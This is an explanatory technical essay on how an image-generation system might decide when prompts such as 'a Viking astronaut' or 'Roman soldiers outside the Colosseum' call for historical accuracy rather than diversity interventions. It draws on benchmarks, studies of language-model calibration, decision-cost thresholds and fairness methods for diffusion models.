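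These findings partly answer the question for this prompt. A spacesuit is necessary in open space, so it stays whatever else changes. A beard and a pale complexion are at most generally true of Vikings, so they may or may not carry over. The model's stock Viking will probably be the one wearing the suit if "Viking" has more influence than "astronaut", but it could be almost anyone if "astronaut" has more. However, spaceflight is necessary for an astronaut and impossible for anyone in the tenth century, and the two exceptions give opposite results for such a conflict.

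Hampton came closer to this problem in a later study of objects that couldn't ordinarily exist, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. He used nine pairs of concepts and analyzed answers from 19 people. By his rough count, they produced about 220 attributes that belonged mainly to one of the original concepts and about 170 new ones. People often resolved the same conflict in opposite ways. For example, because fruit rots and furniture lasts, some imagined a fruit that hardly decayed and others imagined furniture that needed regular replacement.

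"Viking astronaut" can likewise mean either a Norse seafarer in a spacesuit or a modern astronaut with a Viking theme. No historical source can settle which reading is correct. The record applies to the wearer's face only if the wearer is the Norse seafarer.

People are also harder to combine than objects. Hampton and two colleagues studied unlikely pairs such as "socialist stockbroker". Participants rated 63 attributes false of both types but considered 22 of those true of the combination. That is about 35%, compared with about 8% by the strict count in the 1987 experiment, though the rating questions were different. Participants seemed to invent life stories to explain the contradictions. For example, they attributed an Oxford graduate's factory job to laziness or a breakdown.

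A follow-up varied the person's gender, using combinations such as a car mechanic who reads romantic fiction. The new attributes included 19 negative and 8 positive ones for the male versions, and 3 negative and 34 positive ones for the female versions. The participants were British, took part in the 1990s, and judged character rather than appearance, so the numbers don't transfer to pictures. But they are a reason not to have a rewriting step choose gender last, as if it didn't affect the rest of the description. Changing a Viking astronaut from a man to a woman may change the story that viewers read into the image.

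### A benchmark of changed premises

All these rules depend on somebody working out what follows from a premise. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image models can do this. Its benchmark, CF-World, was released in June 2026 and has 1,092 scenarios based on middle-school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology.

Each scenario has three prompts. The factual prompt describes a scene under real laws, such as a person wading in a swimming pool. The explicit counterfactual prompt changes a law and describes the visible result. For example, the water's surface tension is infinitely strong, and a person stands on the surface. The implicit counterfactual prompt gives only the changed law, and the model has to infer the result.

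Lei and colleagues ran 14 models and had two vision-language models score the pictures from 0 to 1. If a model scored below 0.5 on the factual version of a scenario, it got zero for the other two versions. The table gives the average scores from one judge, Qwen3-VL, for seven of the models.

| Model | Factual | Changed law, result described | Changed law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
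| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Every model did worse when the law changed, and worse still when it had to infer the result. The other judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored the best model, Nano Banana Pro, higher, at 0.76 and 0.67 on the two counterfactual levels, but the pattern was the same. Two people who rated 1,000 of the pictures agreed fairly well with both judges. Agreement was weakest for Gemini's scores on the explicit counterfactual prompts, so small differences between models on those scores mean little.

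People find this kind of task difficult too. Friend reports an experiment in which Graesser and colleagues had people read chapters of *Einstein's Dreams*, a novel in which time runs backward in one village and stands still in another. Readers without literary training did no better than chance at judging inferences that depended on the novel's strange versions of time.

Part of the difficulty for image models is the reasoning. BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons before it draws, averaged 0.285 on the hardest level over five runs, against BAGEL's 0.172. This suggests it could help to have a language model work out the consequences of a premise and write them into the prompt, as the rewriting step already can, so that the image model doesn't have to infer them. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which can also reason before it draws, was not in the comparison and may already do better.

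Describing the result only partly solves the problem, since the best models still lost about a fifth to a third of their factual score on explicit prompts. Lei and colleagues suspected that familiar nouns push models toward the usual image. When they replaced the key nouns with descriptions, all ten open-source models they tested improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Replacing "Viking" with "a seafarer in a wool tunic" might therefore weaken the stock image a little.

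The same ten models did much better with unusual combinations of things than with changed laws. They scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on 113 rarely paired concepts, against 0.92 or more on common pairs. These results suggest that a model is more likely to produce a recognizable Viking astronaut, which is an unusual combination, than a believable Norse city, which requires reasoning about the consequences of a lasting Norse colony. CF-World includes neither example.

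The benchmark also leaves out ambiguous scenarios, which are what make alternate history a problem for a gate. Its instructions for writing scenarios excluded any with several equally plausible visual results, and reviewers rejected many candidates because the result wasn't clear enough. A Norse city 500 years after the change would have been excluded, because several different populations are reasonable. The scoring also doesn't cover the race, gender or period dress of the people shown, so a model could get full marks for a pool that holds its swimmers up even if it made every swimmer a young white man.

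## Confidence that a prompt asks for historical accuracy

When a gate classifies an ambiguous prompt such as "Roman soldiers outside the Colosseum", it can also report how likely the classification is to be right. It usually does this with a single number, the confidence p, which is the probability that the user wants historical accuracy. Because a single user either wants accuracy or doesn't, p can only be checked over many users. If p is 0.6 for this prompt, about 60 of every 100 people who type it should want the ancient legionaries.

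The number doesn't determine what the system should draw. For that, the developer also has to decide how bad each mistake is.

### The cost rule

Let a be the cost of applying the diversity intervention for a user who wanted accuracy, and b the cost of suspending it for a user who didn't. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the gate applies the intervention, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × a. If it suspends the intervention, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × b. Applying the intervention is cheaper when

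p × a < (1 − p) × b.

Adding p × b to both sides gives p × (a + b) < b, so the gate should diversify when

p < b / (a + b).

Suppose a developer thinks that one wrongly altered picture of the Founding Fathers does as much harm as nine needlessly uniform pictures of other people. Then a = 9, b = 1, and the threshold is 0.1, so the gate diversifies only if the estimated probability that the user wants accuracy is below 0.1. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so a = 900 and b = 100 would give the same threshold.

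A threshold this low suspends the intervention for many people who didn't want historical accuracy. Suppose p is 0.15 for each of 100 prompts. Diversifying all of them gives an expected loss of 15 × 9 = 135, while suspending the intervention for all of them gives an expected loss of 85 × 1 = 85. The rule therefore suspends it, although about 85 of the 100 users didn't want historical accuracy. A company that has just been through something like the Gemini episode will be tempted to choose a very high value for *a*, and its gate will then treat almost any hint of the past as a request for accuracy.

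Both costs vary. The cost a depends on the prompt, because racially varied Nazi soldiers offended people far more than a varied Roman legion would. The cost b depends on the image model, because suspending the intervention does more damage when the model draws nearly everyone as white, as the two models in Balestri's test did. A developer who estimates the costs by counting complaints will probably set b too low, because a user who gets an absurd picture of the Founding Fathers posts it online, while a narrow range of faces shows up only across many pictures.

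### When a switch is enough

If the gate has only two actions and one fixed threshold, it reduces the confidence to a yes/no signal. With a threshold of 0.1, it treats prompts scored 0.11 and 0.99 the same way.

A developer may prefer to leave the step out. An on/off rule such as "suspend the intervention if the prompt names a real event or person" is easy to test, because engineers can write a list of prompts with the expected answer for each. Users can learn what it does. An agency checking a product against Executive Order 14319 could read the rule in the product's standing instructions, whereas a probability from a language model would give it little to inspect. The threshold may also need to be reset when the language model is updated, because a new version can shift every probability it reports.

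The case for a number is stronger when several products share a gate. The costs in this table are only illustrative.

| Product | a | b | Diversify if p is below | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrations for history textbooks | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | Suspend | Suspend |
| General chatbot | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Apply | Suspend |
| Stock images for advertisers | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | Apply | Apply |

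One team can build the gate and measure its accuracy once, and each product can then choose its own threshold. If the gate returned only yes or no, every product would have to use a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is in one product.

A number is also useful when the system has a third option, such as asking the user. If a question causes a loss of c in time and annoyance, and the answer always settles whether the prompt asks for historical accuracy, the system should ask whenever c is lower than both p × a, the expected loss from diversifying, and (1 − p) × b, the expected loss from suspending the intervention. With a = 9, b = 1 and c = 0.5, it diversifies when p is below about 0.06, suspends the intervention when p is above 0.5, and asks in between. Prompts at 0.11 and 0.99, which are both above the old threshold of 0.1, now get different treatment. Asking helps most at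 that threshold, where either guess has an expected loss of 0.9, so the system should never ask if c is above 0.9.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about factual claims in general. A continuous score can express degrees of reliability, so a system can use it to decide when to verify a claim, send it for review or decline to answer.

### Doubt about the user and mixture in the scene

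Suppose a gate assigns 0.5 to both "Roman soldiers outside the Colosseum" and "a Viking astronaut". For the Colosseum prompt, 0.5 means that half of users want antiquity and half want present-day Rome. Asking a user one question would show which one they want.

For the astronaut prompt, whoever built the gate may have meant that the scene is about half historical. That describes how mixed the scene is, and it would be the same even if every user wanted the same picture. The cost rule can't handle this case because it works only if one of the two actions is right. If every user wants a Norse face in a modern spacesuit, neither a fully historical scene nor a freely varied one is right.

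The astronaut prompt is also somewhat ambiguous, and asking the user would resolve that. If the user answers "a real Norse seafarer, and please get the braids right", the confidence that the prompt asks for historical accuracy rises to nearly 1. But the user still wants the spacesuit, so the scene remains part historical and part invented, whatever else we learn about the user or the tenth century.

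The engineer James Bezdek illustrated the difference between degree and probability with two bottles that a thirsty traveler finds in the desert. The liquid in one is drinkable to degree 0.91, meaning it closely resembles good drinking water. The liquid in the other has a 0.91 probability of being drinkable, so it is most likely fine but could be acid. Once the traveler knows what each bottle contains, the probability changes to 1 or 0, but the degree stays at 0.91.

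Philosophers developed degrees of truth mainly for vague words. On this view, "he is bald" can be 0.7 true of a man with thinning hair, even if everyone knows exactly how much hair he has. In the simplest system, the truth of "not A" is 1 minus the truth of A, and "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts.

Kit Fine raised a well-known objection to that system. If a patch of color is halfway between red and pink, then "it is red" and "it is pink" are each 0.5 true. The rule for "and" makes "it is red and it is pink" 0.5 true as well, but the two colors exclude each other, so the sentence should be plainly false. Similarly, in the astronaut example, if "the wearer was born in the tenth century" and "the wearer was born in the twentieth" are each half true, the rule makes it half true that the wearer was born in both. A rewriting step that combined scores this way might produce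 a prompt for a blend of two people when the prompt should describe only one.

Dorothy Edgington avoids the problem by combining degrees the way probabilities combine, so two claims that exclude each other are never true together to any degree. But this makes a degree even easier to mistake for a probability.

Critics also object to the precision of degrees. If one engineer gives a scene a degree of 0.62 and another gives it 0.70, it is hard to see what observation could show that either is wrong. A developer can check a confidence, however, by finding out how many users wanted accuracy. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, so on his view a degree only measures our ignorance.

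A more practical objection for image prompts is that most mixed scenes aren't vague. The astronaut's spacesuit is entirely modern, and on one reading the face is entirely Norse. A single score for the whole scene doesn't show which parts are historical and which are modern. "Guests at a Viking costume party" puts modern people in Viking clothes, while "Vikings in business suits at a board meeting" puts Vikings in modern clothes. Both scenes might score 0.5, but the party guests should vary while their clothes follow the theme, and nearly the reverse is true of the board meeting.

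A degree suits the lasting Norse colony somewhat better, because real history constrains that scene less and less between 1050 and 1520. Even there, the degree could signal that neither setting of the switch is right, but not what the system should draw.

### How well language models state their confidence

The cost rule works only if p is close to the true fraction of users who want accuracy. If the threshold is 0.1, a gate that sets p to 0.2 for prompts where only 5% of users want accuracy will take the wrong action on all of them.

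Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, is not enough on its own. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If 20% of users want historical accuracy, a gate that always reports 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same score to a prompt for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and a prompt for a person walking a dog.

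The gate also has to rank prompts correctly, an ability researchers call discrimination. They often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that asks for historical accuracy gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A method can do well on one of these two abilities and poorly on the other. Srey and colleagues tested confidence scores on true and false statements in eight languages. Their own method compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the same sentence when the prompt presents it as factual and as non-factual. In English, the method reached an AUROC of 0.78, with an average gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In Hindi, the gap was only 6 points, but the AUROC was 0.58. A developer who looked only at calibration would conclude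 that the method worked much better in Hindi, even though it barely separated true statements from false ones in that language.

A gate built on a commercial language model would probably just prompt the model for a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

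Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. In each family, the larger model of a generation was better calibrated than the smaller one. This matters for a gate because a developer who has to run it on every prompt will want a small, cheap model.

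Flash-Lite's answers also clustered, nearly always at about 25% or between 80% and 100%. If a gate's confidence scores clustered this way, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 would give almost the same decisions, and the products in the table above would gain little from setting their own thresholds.

One group of questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, resembles the gate's task because the model lacked the information to answer. On these questions, models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance level for four options, although they were right more often than that. For a yes-or-no question about what a user wants, the equivalent would be 50%. That is above the threshold of 0.1, so it would suspend the intervention every time the model couldn't tell what the user wanted.

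Much larger errors are possible. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only 9, about 10%. Stating 50% for every problem would have earned a better Brier score.

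The model's ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. Part of the overconfidence may come from selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates itself most likely to solve will tend to pick ones it has misjudged. Solving an open conjecture is also very different from guessing what somebody wants in a picture.

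The figures show how a developer could repair a badly calibrated gate. Suppose a gate's scores were inflated in the same way and the threshold was 0.1. Every stated score was at least 0.5, so the gate would suspend the intervention in every case. But the actual rate was about 5% for the 61 cases with stated scores below 0.7, which is low enough to diversify, and about 23% for the 26 cases at 0.7 or above. A developer who had measured this could raise the threshold to 0.7 on the model's own scale and get sensible decisions despite the inflated scores. No similar adjustment would fix a gate that ranks prompts badly.

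The wording of the request for a probability also matters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) studied six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Training the models to follow instructions and using them in the normal chat format raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 6 to about 22 percentage points.

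The researchers then showed each model the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the confidence measure. They were better calibrated when it appeared as the user's. A gate could therefore present "this person wants a historically accurate picture" as someone else's suggestion and ask the model how likely it is to be right. If the model instead rates a reading it has already chosen, the rating will probably be too high.

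All of these models have successors, which may be better calibrated. The studies also measured confidence in answers or proofs that somebody could mark as right or wrong, which differs from the gate's task.

### Recognizing when group differences matter

Before a gate can estimate how likely a user is to want accuracy, it has to detect whether race or gender matters to the prompt. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested a similar ability in text. They cite Gemini's racially diverse Nazis as an example of a wider problem in which developers often treat any distinction between groups as unfair. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

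Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are about facts, such as US law or the religious makeup of countries. The other four depend on values, such as which of two insults is more harmful. In each set, the right answer singles out a group in 1,000 questions and treats the groups alike in the other 1,000.

One pair of questions is about a costume party with a cash prize. The first is whether a Lakota tribal member, a Caucasian American or neither should avoid wearing a war bonnet, and the expected answer is the Caucasian American. The second replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, and the expected answer is that both should feel equally free to wear it. An image gate controls who may appear in a picture of such a party, not who may wear what, but the clothes still determine whether ancestry matters.

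Wang and colleagues report two scores. DiffAware is the share of "difference" questions on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by that number plus the cases where the model singled out a group it should have treated the same as the other. Random guessing gives one third on both. For image prompts, a low DiffAware score resembles over-diversification, because the model misses a difference that matters.

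In late 2024 they tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored 0.95 or more on two popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always lowered DiffAware scores, even on factual questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

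The same thing happened in an ordinary chat when somebody asked for actors to play the last emperor of China and added that the answer shouldn't rely on stereotypes. The chatbot suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed. None of these experiments used image prompts, but a diversity instruction in a rewriting step may well have a similar effect on a language model's judgment of historical prompts. It therefore seems safer to run the gate as a separate request without that instruction.

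Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, give another explanation for the low scores. They argue that models often can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. To test this, they had each model first decide whether group membership mattered in the situation and then answer the question. They tried this on the four value-based question sets with ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna, and it gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

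The first step works as an on/off gate, so its errors are informative. Group membership mattered in exactly half of the questions. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna, including a version in which the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step.

| Question set | First step: "group matters" | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, two steps | Accuracy, first step corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
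| Harmful assumptions | 28% | 57% | 69% | 73% |
| Harmful phrases | 33% | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Affirmative action | 97% | 60% | 52% | 86% |
| Cultural appropriation | 11% | 68% | 61% | 82% |

On the last two sets, the extra step made this model less accurate overall, even though its DiffAware scores rose. When the researchers supplied the correct first answer, accuracy rose well above its original level. The model could evidently apply the distinction when given it, but could not reliably make it on its own. On the other two sets, the correct first answer made little or no difference.

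The results don't fit a simple preference for equal treatment either, because several smaller models decided in the first step that group membership mattered in nearly every question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the task may only have moved the shortcut to the first step.

These sets also reflect disputed values, which Wang and colleagues state for each set. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of the answers differently. The first step produced a label without a probability, so the results show how well models separate the two situations but not how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

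### Telling real things from invented ones

Some prompts can be identified as fictional because they name something fictional. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured how well a small open model, Qwen3-8B, recognizes such names. They asked it whether an entity was real or fictional and recorded the probabilities it gave to "real" and "fictional" as the next word, averaged over nine versions of the question.

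Each fictional item was paired with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The score is the average probability of "real" for the real items minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.992 with well-known fiction and 0.938 with invented names that it could never have seen, such as the mineral "orrenite" or the "Ondari River". Most of the difference came from lower probabilities for the real items paired with the invented names, which averaged 0.946, while the invented names averaged 0.008. A gate that made the corresponding mistake would treat an obscure historical person as a fictional character and vary their appearance.

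Training can weaken this ability. The researchers trained 25 copies of the model, each on documents that presented one false claim as true. On the invented names, these copies averaged only 0.620, mainly because they accepted many more of the names as real.

Even a small model can thus tell that Hogwarts is fictional, and the check should also work for a dragon over a monastery. But it doesn't help with most mixed prompts. In "a Viking astronaut" and "guests at a Viking costume party", every noun refers to something that exists or existed. Only the combination is invented in the first prompt, and nothing may be invented in the second. The prompt about a lasting Norse settlement names a real place and a real people, and only the verb "lasted" makes it counterfactual.

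### Measuring the number on real prompts

None of these studies measured a model's confidence that a user wants historical accuracy. A developer could do so by collecting prompts that contain something historical, scoring them with the gate, and asking the people who wrote them what they wanted. Hired raters would be cheaper, but they would have to guess what those people wanted.

The right answer for a short prompt will often be split between accuracy and invention, because people who type the same words want different pictures. Results from Ross and colleagues on phrases like "fake crowd" suggest that language models may not reproduce such splits well.

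A low threshold also requires a lot of data. Suppose the developer finds 100 prompts that the gate scored close to 0.1, and 10 of the writers wanted accuracy. The true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, so the developer wouldn't know which side of the threshold these prompts belong on. If 100 out of 1,000 writers wanted accuracy, the range would narrow to about 8% to 12%.

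## Random choice and partial strength as ways to act on a graded signal

A developer may not want to use a threshold to turn a confidence score into a yes or no. If the gate outputs 0.5, the system could instead apply the diversity intervention to a random half of the images, or to every image at half strength. For "Roman soldiers outside the Colosseum", random choice gives some pictures of ancient legionaries and some of the costumed men who pose for tourists. With half strength, every picture may show something between the two, which is probably not what any user wanted.

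Half strength also requires a change that can be scaled. Researchers with access to the inside of an image model can scale the numbers it computes with. A rewriting step that adds "show people of varied races" to a prompt can't be scaled this way, and the effect of changing the phrase to "somewhat varied races" depends on how the image model interprets it. Random choice works with either kind of system because it only determines whether to make the change.

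### Mixing two kinds of picture or averaging them

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, describe the images a model produces for a prompt as a weighted sum:

p(x | y) = Σ p(x | z, y) × p(z | y), summed over the values of z.

Here p( ) means "the probability of", y is the prompt, x is an image, and z is a value of some attribute, such as "female" for gender. The term p(z | y) is the share of images with that value, and p(x | z, y) describes what those images look like. If a model draws firefighters as men 95% of the time, a developer can change the shares of men and women to 50% each without changing how the model draws either. The same formula works for a gate if z is the reading of the prompt, "historical" or "not historical", and the shares come from the confidence.

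Statisticians call this sum a mixture. A system can sample from it by picking a value of z at random, in the right proportions, and then generating a picture with that value.

An engineer with two readings of a prompt could average them instead of choosing one at random. Many image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. At each step the model estimates a score, the direction in which to change the noisy picture to make it more probable. The engineer could compute the score for each reading and follow a weighted average of the two.

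For the result to match the mixture, the weights must depend on the picture so far. Once a legionary has begun to appear, the historical score should get nearly all the weight. Those weights are hard to compute, so Sakurai and Sato assume they depend only on the prompt, which makes them fixed. With fixed weights, the target is no longer the mixture. An equal average of two scores, for example, is the score of the geometric mean of the two distributions, which is the square root of their product, rescaled. A product is large only where neither factor is small, so this method favors pictures that are fairly plausible under both readings.

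Suppose, for example, that a single number x describes each picture. Historical pictures follow a bell curve with variance 1 centered at −2, and non-historical pictures follow the same curve centered at +2. An equal mixture of the two keeps both peaks, and at x = 0 it is only about a quarter as high as at either peak.

The scores of the two curves are −(x + 2) and −(x − 2). Their average is −x, the score of a single bell curve with variance 1 and its peak at 0, so the most common result is now one that was rare under either reading. About 68% of the averaged pictures fall between −1 and 1, compared with 16% of the pictures from the mixture.

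A picture that has reached x = 1 shows why. It is much more likely to belong to the non-historical curve, so the correct weights are about 98% for that curve and 2% for the historical one. The combined score is then +0.93, which pushes the picture on toward +2. With fixed equal weights, the score is −1, which pushes it back toward 0. Higher confidence in the historical reading only moves the single peak. At a weight of 70%, the peak is at −0.8, still well short of the historical pictures at −2.

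In this example, averaging the scores at every step gives exactly the geometric mean because the two curves have the same width. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* that it generally doesn't, so in a real model averaging only approximates the geometric mean.

Razafindralambo and colleagues also compared random choice with averaging by combining several diffusion models. With four models trained on photographs of faces, picking one model at random for each picture gave an error of 20.4 on a standard measure of realism and variety, against 23.4 for averaging the models' scores. The relative gap was similar for five models trained on small pictures from ten categories, with two categories left out of each model's training. There the errors were 5.9 for random choice and 7.1 for averaging. They suspect that averaging concentrated on the material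 that all five models had in common. None of these models used prompts, so the results apply to two readings of a prompt only by analogy.

Averaging does less harm when the alternatives are alike. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a classifier to set weights that depend on the picture, but allows a plain average when the distributions are close. Two shades of brown for a tunic are probably close enough to average, while a Roman legionary and a living man in plastic armor probably aren't.

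In practice, FairT2I avoids the problem by drawing one value for each image and adding it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". The value stays the same at every step, so the images come from the mixture, although Sakurai and Sato present the draw as a way to estimate the fixed-weight average with little compute.

### Changing the odds with a temperature

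FairT2I also has a setting, called the temperature T, that makes the random choice more or less even. It gives each value z a similarity score s(y, z), which measures how strongly the prompt suggests that value, and sets

p(z | y) = exp(s(y, z) / T) / Σ exp(s(y, z′) / T), summed over all values z′.

Sakurai and Sato suggest setting s to the logarithm of a real-world proportion, such as the share of CEOs who are women. The formula then raises each proportion to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, a 90/10 split stays as it is. At T = 2, the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are about 0.95 and 0.32, a ratio of 3 to 1, so the split becomes 75/25. At T = 4 it is about 63/37, and it approaches 50/50 as T grows.

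This gives a developer graded control without blending, because every picture still shows one definite value. But raising T can distort historical proportions. If one soldier in 7,500 at Antietam was a woman, T = 2 raises the proportion to about one in 88, so a picture of a hundred soldiers would usually include a woman. A group with a proportion of exactly zero stays at zero for any finite T, so a fixed attribute stays fixed only if every alternative starts at zero.

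Sakurai and Sato gave every value an equal chance, which is the limit as the temperature T grows, and didn't test intermediate temperatures. A language model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3) listed the attributes that a picture might show in a biased way and the possible values of each, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew the pictures. Twenty people then rated sets of nine pictures from 1 to 5.

| Prompts and method | Diversity | Match to prompt | Quality |
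|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, unchanged | 2.79 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Occupations, GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.79 | 3.96 |
| Occupations, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.75 | 3.93 | 4.04 |
| General prompts, unchanged | 2.76 | 4.16 | 4.05 |
| General prompts, GPT-4o | 3.44 | 4.02 | 4.16 |
| General prompts, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.34 | 4.02 | 4.13 |

Diversity improved clearly, but the pictures matched the prompt slightly less well. In a separate automated comparison of 210 pictures of CEOs per method, about 86% of the unmodified model's pictures most resembled white men. With either language model's lists, no combination of ethnicity and gender made up more than 15% of the pictures.

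A random draw can select only from the values on the list, though. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "female" as the gender for 14 of 131 occupations and only "male" for 21. Its pictures of nurses included almost no men, and 49% of the pictures most resembled multiracial women.

The lists can also include too much. For the prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o listed race, gender and "contemporary" or "historical" as values to choose between, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration. Sakurai and Sato illustrate the method with prompts such as "a knight holding a long sword", but FairT2I does not check whether history limits who the knight could be, so it would need a separate gate.

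### Removing group information from a prompt

A system can also apply partial strength to the prompt before drawing starts. An image model first turns the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) edits the embedding so that it carries less information about race or gender.

The method starts with short prompts labeled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and calculates how each group's average embedding differs from the others. It then looks for a projection that compresses the embedding into fewer dimensions, keeping as much of the prompt's meaning as possible while discarding the directions that separate the groups. One setting controls how heavily the method penalizes leftover group information. Keeping fewer dimensions tends to balance the groups better but makes the pictures less faithful to the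 prompt.

The projection changes every picture in the same way, and the results can be too neutral, such as a man who looks feminine. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues move the embedding back along a group's direction by a random amount, taken from the range found in real prompts about that group. In their illustration, a male firefighter has a beard with this added noise and is clean-shaven without it. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, especially since many fire departments require firefighters to shave so that their breathing masks seal. But the design is informative, because the method first pulls every prompt toward the middle and then needs a random draw to restore ordinary variety.

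Fu and colleagues measured fairness on a scale from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. On 100 occupations, their method raised the gender score from 0.167 for unmodified Stable Diffusion to 0.560. For two groups, those scores correspond to splits of about 92/8 and 72/28. The race score rose from 0.193 to 0.389. When the method handled gender and race together, the scores were 0.537 for gender and 0.320 for race.

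Writing a group into each prompt did better still, scoring 0.732 for gender and 0.444 for race, and the images matched the prompts about as well. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because someone has to write each prompt by hand. A language model can do this automatically, as in FairT2I.

A half-strength change to an embedding may produce some clearly male and some clearly female faces, rather than a half-and-half face in each picture. When Fu and colleagues gradually increased the noise for "firefighter", the pictures went from mostly men to mostly women, with a fairly even balance in between. But the test used software that labels every face male or female, so its counts can't show how many faces were ambiguous. *LightFair* (2025) relies on getting a mix of male and female faces from an in-between prompt. To get equal numbers of each, it retrains the part of the model that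 processes the prompt so that "CEO" is equally far from typical pictures of men and of women.

Fu and colleagues also tested three prompts with traditionally male subjects: "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". FairImagen still produced mostly men, as did most of the other methods. Writing a group into each prompt added some women. Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen doesn't override a strong gender association when the context justifies it.

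That conclusion is too generous, because FairImagen has no information about history. It keeps the figures male when the model's association with men is strong enough to survive the projection, whether that association comes from the historical record or from a stereotype. The record is clear that popes and kings of France were men, but whether all medieval smiths were men depends on the evidence. The test also covered only gender, while much of the anger at Gemini was about race. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for prompts closely tied to a culture or period.

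None of the three prompts mixed history with invention. For "guests dressed as the Pope", the same strong association might make every guest a man, and FairImagen has no way to detect that the guests are not diverse enough.

### Four pictures from one prompt

When a system returns several pictures at once, random choice can easily give at least one of them the less likely reading. Suppose the gate assigns a 70% probability that the user wants historical accuracy, and the system draws a reading separately for each of four pictures. The chance that all four are historical is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so about 76% of the time at least one picture uses the non-historical reading.

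The system could instead draw one reading at random and use it for the whole set. The table compares this with two non-random methods.

| How the system chooses | All four historical | Some of each | None historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each picture | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| One draw for the whole set | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| A fixed quota of three to one | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The likelier reading every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |

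For a user who wants accuracy, separate draws and a single draw both produce an average of 1.2 wrong pictures out of four. A teacher who plans to print all four as a series is still better off with the single draw, which gives a fully historical set 70% of the time. Separate draws are better for someone who will keep only one picture, since at least one of the four will be historical 99% of the time.

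If the two kinds of error are equally bad, choosing the likelier reading gives 70% of users what they want. A single random draw weighted 70 to 30 does so for only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Random choice also has no advantage when one error is worse than the other. If the system applies the intervention with probability q, the expected harm lies between that of always applying it and that of never applying it, so the less harmful of those two policies is at least as good as any random choice.

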